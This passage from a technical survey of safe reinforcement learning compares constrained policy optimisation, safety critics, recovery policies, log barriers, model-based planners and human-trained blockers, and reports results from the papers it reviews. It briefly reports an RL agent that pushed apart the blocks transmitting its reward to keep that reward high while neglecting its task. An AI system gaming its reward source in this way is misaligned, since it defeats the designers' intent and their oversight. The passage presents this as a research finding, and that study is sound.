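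In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) report this delay in a simulated four-legged robot. They rewarded it for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower area. With a Lagrangian method, the robot roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its constraint violations rose sharply. In a simpler task, they started the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the agent within its limit but greatly reduced its reward. A high starting multiplier is also not a general solution because the multiplier falls while the agent behaves safely, and a newly learned skill can then increase violations faster than the multiplier rises.

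Several researchers have tried to make the multiplier $\lambda$ respond faster. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used a standard engineering controller so that $\lambda$ also reacts to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how quickly it is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more general controller that also estimates and compensates for outside disturbances, and reports smaller oscillations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with methods that set a separate multiplier for each state. Generating these multipliers with a neural network tends to make the oscillations worse, partly because the network also sets them too high for safe states near a hazard. Faster controllers shorten the overshoot, but they still rely on measured costs, so if the cost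 is a death, the agent has to cause one before $\lambda$ responds.

### Predicting the cost of an update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) estimates the cost of a new policy before adopting it. Achiam and colleagues designed it to keep every policy during training close to the limit. From the current policy $\pi_k$, each update solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

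The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and $A_c(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. The averages run over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take there. This lets CPO estimate the new policy's cost from data it already has, but the estimate is good only if both policies visit similar states. The last condition therefore keeps the policies similar by limiting $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, to at most $\delta$. The trust region is the set of policies within this distance of the current one.

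CPO also uses a multiplier, but it computes a new one for each update, so it has no old value to correct. In the delivery example, it could estimate after batch 3 that driving faster would lead to three collisions, and keep the speed unchanged.

The estimate can be wrong, and Achiam and colleagues proved how wrong it can be in the worst case:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

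Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.07.

Even this bound applies only to an exact solution. In practice, CPO uses a linear approximation of the cost and estimates everything from sampled episodes. When the estimated cost exceeds the limit and no step within the trust region would bring it back under, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that only lowers cost. Sampled estimates are especially unreliable for rare catastrophes, because most batches contain none and CPO then estimates the cost at zero. The constraint also limits only the expected cost, so a policy that satisfies it can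 still have catastrophic episodes.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on the circle task and on a task where agents collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. In most of these tests, they also added a cost based on a learned estimate of the agent's chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Without this addition, CPO still came close to the limit. Fixed penalties did much worse on a four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Like a Lagrangian method, CPO needs a cost signal and a cost limit, and its guarantee also requires a starting policy that is already within the limit.

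### When the budget is zero

If every violation is a catastrophe, the natural budget is zero, which both approaches handle badly. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that a Lagrange multiplier can then only rise, because cost is never negative. The agent behaves unsafely if the multiplier starts too low and stays overcautious if it starts too high.

CPO can get stuck in a different way, with a policy that is safe but does little work. For example, a robot may be able to earn reward only in a workshop where one machine is safe and another is dangerous. At first it sometimes picks the dangerous one. It can lower its cost by learning to pick the safe machine, but also by staying out of the workshop. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small problem of this form that CPO never makes the agent enter more often than it did at the start.

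At each update, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) requires only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to gain reward. In practice it computes one step that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, then blends them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$ the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so the blend is one sixth reward step and five sixths cost step. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives CPO.

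Wagner and colleagues prove that in problems with finitely many states and actions where a zero-cost policy exists, exact updates with $\beta$ below 1 converge to zero cost and to the best reward possible at that cost. They also compare the practical version with ten other methods on seven simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with the budget at zero and 20 million training steps per agent. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation at the end of training, followed by the "safe reward", which counts an episode with a violation as zero.

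| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 59%, −0.29 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 65%, −0.13 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 57%, 18 |

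CPO was the safer method on several tasks, but its safe reward was negative on five of the seven. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on all seven, but it broke a safety rule in about a third of episodes on the two Goal tasks. None of the eleven methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods, and recommend additional safeguards at deployment.

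When Wagner and colleagues raised the budget to 15 for the other methods, these became much less safe on the easier tasks without getting substantially higher rewards. The paper does not address safety during training, which it assumes takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm.

### Critics that estimate the chance of failure

An agent trained with any of these methods carries out whatever action its policy picks. A safety critic checks each action before the agent takes it. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the critic is a neural network $Q_C(s,a)$ that estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. It needs only a signal that is 1 when a failure happens and 0 otherwise, not a list of forbidden states.

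The critic learns like an ordinary value function, by moving its estimate of failure risk at each step towards its estimate for the next step. After a failure, the estimate for the last action rises, and further training raises the estimates for the actions that led up to it. A critic can therefore flag an irrecoverable state without predicting the agent's next observation. But because it doesn't learn how failures come about, it has little basis for judging danger until it has trained on some.

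For actions the agent has seldom tried, the estimate could be wrong in either direction. An overestimate of the danger loses some reward, whereas an underestimate may let a fatal action through. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\,[Q_C(s,a)]\; -\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\pi}\,[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)$$

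This term lowers the danger estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. As a result, actions that the policy favours but that rarely appear in the data get higher estimates than the data alone would support.

Before each step the agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it if $Q_C(s,a)$ is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the candidate with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

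$$(1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\chi = 0.03$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a recent failure rate of 1%, the agent accepts only actions with an estimated risk of at most 0.0002. If the recent rate was above 3%, the threshold is negative and no probability can meet it.

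Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit the size of each policy update, as CPO does, and prove that with high probability each new policy satisfies

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \chi + w + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $w$ is the same worst-case error term as in CPO's bound, $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the added risk of the policy's actions. The failure probability stays below $\chi$ only if this overstatement is large enough to cancel both errors. In the worst case, with the experiments' settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\Delta$ would have to be about 28. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic's estimates at 1, so $\Delta$ cannot be that large, and the theorem cannot guarantee in advance that their agents stay within the limit. The proof also assumes that every action passes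 the threshold, which they acknowledge is untrue early in training, when the agent sometimes has to take the least risky candidate.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. The five simulated tasks included steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. Bharadhwaj and colleagues plot the failure rates and summarise them as up to 50% lower than with earlier safe exploration methods, at similar or better reward. The agents with conservative critics got close to zero failures much sooner than CPO did, and their failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

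Even with $\chi = 0$, the agent failed quite a few times early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent cannot avoid all failures if it learns about failure only through the failure signal. They prove that if the designer tightens $\chi$ over time, total failures grow at most with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps bring at most about ten times as many failures. Starting the critic with 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe states reduced failures further in the car task.

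### A second policy for emergencies

Drawing another action doesn't help if the policy proposes only dangerous ones. A car whose policy has learned to accelerate may not propose hard braking once in 100 draws. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. The recovery policy is trained only to lower the risk estimated by a safety critic, and it chooses the action when the critic rates the task policy's proposal as too risky.

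If the task policy proposes "accelerate" and the recovery policy brakes, recording only the braking would prevent the task policy from learning what its proposal led to. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead record the outcome under the proposed action, so the task policy learns that accelerating near a pedestrian slows the car down and earns little reward. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

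Recovery RL has to learn about danger before training starts, from recorded examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these examples by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Causing some violations under supervision so that fewer happen unsupervised is reasonable for a robot arm that knocks over blocks, but not for a car that hits people. In one block-lifting task, the method worked well with only 1,000 recorded steps and much worse with fewer. Skipping this pretraining hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy once training began.

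Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of completed tasks to violations over all of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method across six simulated tasks, and about three times as high on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The other methods with a safety critic received the same recorded violations, so access to that data does not explain their lower ratios.

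When violations happened, the recovery policy was usually already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to avoid the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues also built a version whose recovery policy plans with a learned dynamics model. Both versions did well on the navigation tasks, but the model-free version did much worse than the model-based one on the two block-lifting tasks. They suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

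### Staying inside the limit from the start

The best theoretical case for safe exploration without a model comes from log-barrier methods. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed the underlying algorithm. Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, apply it to agents that must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps without leaving a safe region. Let $P(\theta)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ succeeds, and $q$ the lowest acceptable probability. The agent maximises

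$$J_r(\theta) + \eta \log\big(P(\theta) - q\big)$$

and the gradient of this is

$$\nabla J_r(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{P(\theta)-q}\,\nabla P(\theta)$$

The fraction weights the constraint as a Lagrange multiplier would, but it rises before the policy crosses the limit. With $\eta = 0.01$, it is 0.1 at a margin of 0.1, 1 at 0.01, and 10 at 0.001.

A large update could still cross the barrier, so before each update the algorithm runs a batch of episodes, estimates the remaining safety margin conservatively, and shortens the step to stay within it. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy during training meets the safety requirement and the final one is close to the best available. Their result shows that an agent can explore safely without a dynamics model, at least when "safely" means that the probability of failure stays below a stated level.

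The proof has several conditions:

- The agent starts from a policy that already meets the requirement with room to spare. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest using dynamic programming to check that such a policy exists, but this requires the transition probabilities, which a model-free agent does not have.
- Near the limit, some small change to the parameters always raises $P$ at no less than a fixed rate, so the policy can always move back towards safety.
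- The logarithms of the action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.
- For the final policy to be close to the best one, the agent must also keep exploring enough, and the chosen family of policies must be rich enough to contain good ones.

Like Luo and Ma's model-based method, this approach needs a safe starting policy. The exploration condition is a bigger problem. A softmax policy satisfies it if its parameters stay within fixed bounds, but then every action, including fatal ones, has a nonzero probability of being chosen.

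The required probability $q$ must also be less than 1. At $q = 0.99$, an agent can meet the requirement throughout training and still fail in 100 of 10,000 episodes, although in some of these it may only have run out of time. Once the agent has left the safe region, the best policy for this problem no longer takes safety into account for the rest of the episode, which already counts as a failure. This does no harm if the episode ends there, but a robot that can go on to cause more damage needs a different objective.

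The main practical obstacle is the amount of data required. In theory, halving the permitted gap to the best policy takes about 64 times as many episodes. Ni and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper gives a factor of 16 for an algorithm that guarantees zero violation only on average. Ni and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper has no experiments, but Usmanova and colleagues tested their algorithm on reinforcement learning tasks.

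Strict requirements also increase the number of episodes each update needs. At $q = 0.999$, the margin cannot exceed 0.001. By the algorithm's formula, estimating $P$ to within 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 2.6 million episodes per update, and a policy that just meets the requirement would fail in about 2,600 of them. A statistical test designed for rare events would need far fewer episodes. About 4,600 in a row without a failure are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

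## Planning first, then policy gradients, with a blocker

A policy-gradient agent is most dangerous early in training, when it has learned the least. The simplest hybrid method uses a planner for this period, which chooses actions with a learned dynamics model. A policy-gradient agent then starts from the planner's successful episodes and continues training. Meanwhile, a blocker, the classifier that imitates a human overseer, stops any action it classifies as catastrophic.

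### Planning with a learned model

The planner uses model-predictive control. At each step it predicts where many possible sequences of actions would lead, executes only the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the state it actually reaches. Because it keeps replanning, one wrong prediction doesn't necessarily ruin the episode.

The simplest way to search for a good sequence is random shooting. The planner draws $K$ random sequences of $H$ actions, runs each through the model, and picks the one with the highest predicted return:

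$$\max_{k\le K}\ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(\hat s^k_t,a^k_t),\qquad \hat s^k_{t+1}=\hat T(\hat s^k_t,a^k_t)$$

Here $\hat T$ predicts a single next state and $\hat r$ the reward. The number of steps $H$ is the planning horizon.

In the grid with water, only one of the 4,096 six-move sequences takes the agent from the start to the goal. A planner that draws 500 sequences has an 11% chance of finding it, and one that draws 5,000 has a 70% chance. With a horizon of five, no sequence from the start square reaches the goal, so the planner has no basis for choosing "up" over bumping against the edge. It can still stay out of the water if its model is right, because many sequences avoid it and even a small sample contains some of them.

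The cross-entropy method searches more efficiently by concentrating on promising sequences. It draws a batch of sequences from a bell-shaped distribution over actions, keeps the few with the highest predicted return, and moves and narrows the distribution to fit them. It repeats these steps until the distribution is narrow or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

A designer can subtract a large penalty from the predicted return of any sequence that breaks a safety rule, but when few sequences are safe, the planner still keeps some unsafe ones. Suppose a robot must turn by at least 30 degrees to miss a hazard, and the planner keeps the best 12 sequences. Four are safe, with an average turn of 40 degrees, and eight are unsafe, with an average turn of 10. The planner centres the next batch on the average of all 12, which is 20 degrees and leads into the hazard.

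Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, fit the distribution only to sequences predicted to be safe, so the next batch in this example would centre on 40 degrees. If no sequence looks safe, their planner keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. It also runs each sequence through four or five neural networks and counts a step as unsafe if any of them predicts a violation.

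### What a planner achieves on its own

Liu and colleagues tested their planner in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to drive to a goal without entering hazardous areas or touching vases, and each time step in breach of these rules counted as one violation. They compared it with random shooting and with the ordinary cross-entropy method, both of which used penalties. All three planners had the same kind of model and the same way of estimating its uncertainty, so the differences come from the search. These are the average violations in the first 10,000 training steps, over three runs:

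| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random shooting with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust version had between 2.6 and 20 times fewer violations than the other two planners, but slightly less reward. The ordinary cross-entropy method was no safer overall than random shooting.

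The gap between planners and model-free agents was much larger. On the first task, the planners needed about 10,000 steps to converge, half of them random, while a policy-gradient method with a Lagrange multiplier needed about four million. Liu and colleagues describe the planners as 40 times more efficient, but their own figures give 400. They don't list the model-free agents' violations, saying only that the totals were several orders of magnitude larger.

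A rough estimate is consistent with them. The model-free agents had a budget of ten violations per episode, so at Safety Gym's usual 1,000 steps per episode, an agent that used its full budget would have 40,000 violations in four million steps. The designer allowed those violations, so the budget explains part of the gap. But when Liu and colleagues tried lower budgets, the model-free agents' reward fell dramatically.

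The planners had to learn which states were hazardous from recorded violations, so they were not safe from the start. Liu and colleagues regard some early violations as inevitable. They also gave their planner the relative positions of nearby objects instead of the simulator's usual distance-sensor readings, because positions are easier to predict. The problem would be harder for a robot with only a camera.

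### Why hand over to a policy

Even if planning is much safer, one reason to switch to a trained policy is the amount of computation. A trained policy needs only one pass through one network to choose an action. Random shooting, as Liu and colleagues configured it, evaluates 5,000 eight-step sequences with at least four networks, which takes at least 160,000 predictions per action. Their cross-entropy planners need up to 128,000.

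Planning takes even longer when the model has to predict images. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a planner on 50 machines. It took about 15 minutes to complete a 900-step episode that a person plays in about 15 seconds, even though it saved time by executing 50 actions before planning again.

The planner's horizon is another reason. With a short horizon, a planner may detect a danger too late to avoid it, as in the earlier example of the braking car. A longer horizon requires more computation, and errors in the model accumulate over the extra steps. A policy-gradient agent has no such limit because it learns from the return of whole episodes.

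After the handover, the agent no longer predicts where its actions lead. It chooses actions at random from its policy, and it can forget dangers it had learned to avoid. The blocker is meant to catch the resulting mistakes.

### How a blocker works

To build a blocker for their Atari agents, Saunders and colleagues first had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed an action that the person judged catastrophic, the game received a safe action instead and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each state, the proposed action, and whether the person intervened.

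A neural network then learns to predict the person's decision. It gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the blocker stops every action that scores above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low because a missed catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm. If the network scores an unfamiliar danger at 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. A threshold of 0.01 stops it, but also stops many harmless actions. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent is free enough to learn its task.

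The blocker also has to replace the action it stops. Saunders and colleagues used two simple methods. In one, the person specifies a replacement in advance. In the other, the agent receives a penalty and chooses again until the blocker accepts its choice. The blocker always accepts the action it rates least dangerous, so the agent always has an action available.

Once the network performs well on examples held back from its training, the person leaves and the game runs at full speed. The blocker stays on permanently, so it still protects an agent that has forgotten a danger. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one previously rewarded for causing them. Blocking was incomplete in a game with more varied catastrophes.

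All of this relies on a person being able to see a catastrophe coming and prevent it at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that can be prevented this way, which they call locally avoidable. A collision that became certain 25 steps earlier is not locally avoidable. To prevent it, a blocker that judges only the next action would have to learn to recognise irrecoverable states.

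### The cost of human labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to label one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the network needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, the blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic:

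$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

This was affordable because the untrained agent kept trying to do the forbidden thing. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid catastrophes, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had the person overseen an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds} \approx 111 \text{ days}$$

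That is 111 days of continuous work, or 333 eight-hour shifts, to teach a network that a paddle must stay away from the bottom of the screen. Human oversight also takes a long time when an agent reaches some catastrophes only late in training. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year.

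An agent that learns faster does not necessarily save human labour, because it also stops producing examples of catastrophes sooner. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, under supervision. They also suggest model-based agents, which might learn that an action is catastrophic without trying it, as chemists avoid some substances that nobody has been exposed to.

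### Joining the parts

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, combined a planner, a policy-gradient agent and a blocker. They took the idea of starting a policy-gradient agent from a planner's good episodes from a 2018 paper by Nagabandi et al. Training lasts 1,200 episodes:

1. For 50 episodes the agent acts at random, and a neural network learns to predict the next state and reward.
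2. For 150 episodes a random-shooting planner chooses the actions. The network keeps learning from the new data, and the software saves the episodes that reach the goal.
3. The saved episodes give a REINFORCE agent its initial policy, and this agent trains for the remaining 1,000 episodes.

A person blocks dangerous actions during the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps. A blocker trained on those decisions then takes over.

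Prakash and colleagues tested the method in a 4×4 grid with fire as the catastrophic state, and in Island Navigation, the environment from AI Safety Gridworlds that resembles the earlier grid with water. In Island Navigation the agent sees a 32×32-pixel image instead of its coordinates. The comparison agents used REINFORCE for all 1,200 episodes. Prakash and colleagues counted catastrophes over all 1,200 episodes for every method, so the totals include the hybrid's random and planned episodes:

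| Method | 4×4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with blocker | 7 | 22 |

Both versions of the hybrid also reached the maximum reward in both environments, which neither policy-gradient agent did.

The paper's introduction claims a fivefold reduction in catastrophes compared with policy gradients, but no single comparison gives this figure. Without a blocker, the hybrid had 3.3 times fewer catastrophes in the grid and 1.9 times fewer in Island Navigation. When both methods had a blocker, the ratios were 7.7 and 7.1. The four ratios average 5.0, which may be where the claim comes from, though the paper does not explain it. Adding up the catastrophes before dividing gives 3.2. The hybrid with a blocker had 23 times fewer catastrophes in the grid than a policy gradient without one,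 and 8.5 times fewer in Island Navigation.

The blocker helped the hybrid much more than it helped the plain policy gradient. In Island Navigation, it prevented 78% of the hybrid's catastrophes but only 16% of the policy-gradient agent's. Prakash and colleagues attribute this partly to better training data. They trained one blocker on data from the model-based system and another on data from a model-free policy, and tested both on held-out examples from Island Navigation. Accuracy is the share of the blocker's decisions that match the person's, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that it stops.

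| Steps with human labels | Accuracy, model-based data | Recall, model-based data | Accuracy, model-free data | Recall, model-free data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 100% | 57% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 92% | 55% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 78% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

The paper claims that the model-based data gives higher average recall, but its average is 98.0%, compared with 98.5% for the model-free data. The main difference is in false alarms. At 750 steps, the published figures imply that the blocker trained on model-free data stopped more than nine in ten test actions, although only about half were dangerous. A blocker that stops every action has perfect recall, but the agent then cannot learn its task.

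The better data probably did not come from the model. The person labels the first 25 episodes, and the agent acts at random for the first 50 under the training schedule, so most or all of the "model-based" examples would come from random exploration before any planning began. Prakash and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that the model-free agent explores less randomly, but a model-free agent could also act at random for 25 episodes.

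High recall on the test examples also did not prevent every catastrophe during training. The blockers in the main experiment learned from 1,000 labeled steps. With that many, the one trained on model-based data caught every dangerous test action, but the hybrid with a blocker still had 22 catastrophes in Island Navigation. The agent presumably reached situations that the test examples did not cover, where Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that a blocker is least reliable.

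### Is the model responsible?

The environments are so small that the experiment provides little evidence about larger ones. The 4×4 grid has 16 squares and four actions, which gives 64 combinations. The person alone may have watched 1,000 steps, about 16 for each combination. A network could therefore memorise the result of every move instead of generalising to squares it has not visited.

Prakash and colleagues report one total of catastrophes per method, without error bars or the number of runs. If catastrophes were independent events, chance alone could hardly explain the difference between 7 and 54, but it could plausibly explain the one between 157 and 188. Totals usually vary more between training runs than they would if the events were independent, because an early success or failure affects what the agent does afterwards.

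The experiment also lacks a control for the successful episodes. A policy-gradient agent that starts from examples of reaching the goal should have fewer catastrophes wherever the examples come from. A person could have supplied them in a few minutes, and in a grid this small a random agent might have found some. Comparing the hybrid with an agent that starts from such examples would separate the benefit of the model from the benefit of a good start. Letting the planner run for all 1,200 episodes would show whether the handover causes catastrophes.

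The combination had fewer catastrophes than REINFORCE in two tiny environments, but the results do not establish that the dynamics model was the reason.

### Looking ahead before blocking

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the model to extend what a blocker can see. Before each action, their method, MBHI, predicts what would happen if the agent followed its current policy for the next $C$ steps. Four dynamics models make the predictions, and four blocker networks estimate how dangerous each predicted step is. The method averages these estimates at each step and takes the highest average:

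$$p=\max_{1\le c\le C}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{i,j}\ \hat B_i\big(\hat s^{\,j}_{c-1},\,\pi(\hat s^{\,j}_{c-1}),\,\hat s^{\,j}_{c}\big)$$

Here $\hat B_i$ is one of the blocker networks and $\hat s^{\,j}$ is a state predicted by model $j$. If $p$ reaches a threshold, a cross-entropy planner, rather than the policy, chooses the action. The policy and the planner are therefore both in use, with no single point at which one replaces the other.

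The test task PuckWorld-L shows why the blocker needs to look several steps ahead. The puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step and can slow down by at most 0.002 per step, so it needs about 12 steps and 0.16 units to stop. At full speed it covers that distance in just over six steps. A blocker that looked one step ahead would therefore detect the barrier too late, but Xu and colleagues used ten steps, which is enough. In their tests, the exact number made little difference once it was large enough.

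Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of Saunders and colleagues' method that had the same blocker and replacement planner but did not look ahead. Over five runs per task, both methods worked in a version of PuckWorld where the puck could stop at once. Only MBHI effectively prevented catastrophes in the other four tasks, which included PuckWorld-L, a robot arm and a simulated four-legged robot. It had almost no catastrophes in PuckWorld. Two other differences, an exploration bonus and graded penalties near danger, may have contributed, but the contrast between the two PuckWorlds fits the explanation that looking ahead made the difference.

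Some of the model-free agents had few catastrophes because they did not get far enough to be in danger. In one task, the four-legged robot had to get past an obstacle, and an agent trained with PPO did not at first walk far enough to reach it. Its catastrophe count rose suddenly once the agent reached the obstacle.

MBHI is less cautious than its name suggests. It averages the predictions of all its networks and blocks an action only if the average reaches a threshold, which was set at 0.96 and 0.99. If one dynamics model predicts a crash with certainty and the other three predict none, the average is about 0.25 and the action goes ahead. Liu and colleagues' planner would treat the same disagreement as a danger. The published algorithm also begins with 100,000 unchecked random steps to train the models.

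Labelling took the overseer about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the four-legged robot. Xu and colleagues kept the time this short by raising the share of dangerous examples. They hid the penalty for catastrophes so that the agent would not learn to avoid them, and sometimes started it next to the obstacle. This is practical in a simulator but would be dangerous with a real car.

### Human feedback on imagined behaviour

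A person can also label dangers that exist only in the model's predictions, where catastrophes do no harm and can be as frequent as the designer likes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed one such method, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It learns a dynamics model from recorded behaviour and uses it to generate imagined trajectories. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these labels, and a planner then uses both models to act in the real environment.

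ReQueST does not wait for informative examples to turn up. It searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is according to the dynamics model, and $J$ is one of four measures of usefulness. Two of them favour trajectories on which several reward models disagree, or which differ from those already labelled. A third looks for high predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly approves of. The fourth looks for low predicted reward, so that the user sees plenty of suspected dangers. If $\lambda$ is too small, the trajectories become incomprehensible, and if it is too large, they show nothing unusual.

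In a simple navigation task, the trained agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents that used earlier ways of collecting labels failed 75% of the time. But the users were simulated, and the dynamics model learned from random behaviour that could have been unsafe.

Rahtz and colleagues replaced both with real people. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and a dynamics model learned from about ten million frames of their play. One contractor then spent ten hours watching short clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each, rating how good or bad every moment was, with negative values when the agent was near the edge.

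Training with ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training a model-free agent, depending on the size of the arena. All the falls with ReQueST were contractors' mistakes. The model-free agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. Rahtz and colleagues had tried larger penalties for falling, but these kept the model-free agent from learning the task.

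They also repeated the whole procedure using only recordings without a fall, and the finished agent was about as safe as before. This is better evidence than the grid experiments that an agent can learn to avoid a catastrophe that is absent from its data. It worked because people could recognise danger before the catastrophe happened. Rahtz and colleagues describe a case where people could not, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor and nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go.

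In a second version of the arena, two red blocks transmitted the reward to the agent, which was supposed to leave them alone. The model-free agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and it barely did its task. The ReQueST agent, whose reward came from human judgement, was the only agent that could do the task, although it also touched the blocks at times.

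A game with three apples took 170 hours of human effort, and each dynamics model took two weeks to train. The models were not accurate enough over a full episode to test the finished agent in simulation, so its first real test was in the arena.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) reduced the time people spend on feedback. In a car-racing game, ReQueST needed more than three minutes to compute each clip, and its best result took about four hours of waiting. They instead had a person drive inside the learned simulator for five minutes, deliberately including some unsafe driving. The person then compared 500 pairs of short clips from this drive, which took about 66 minutes.

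For each pair, the person first says whether each clip is safe, and states a preference only if both are. The answer becomes a number $\mu$. It is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first, and 0.5 for a tie or if both are unsafe. If the second clip is the better one, $\mu$ is 0 or 0.25. The reward model learns to match

$$\mu \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

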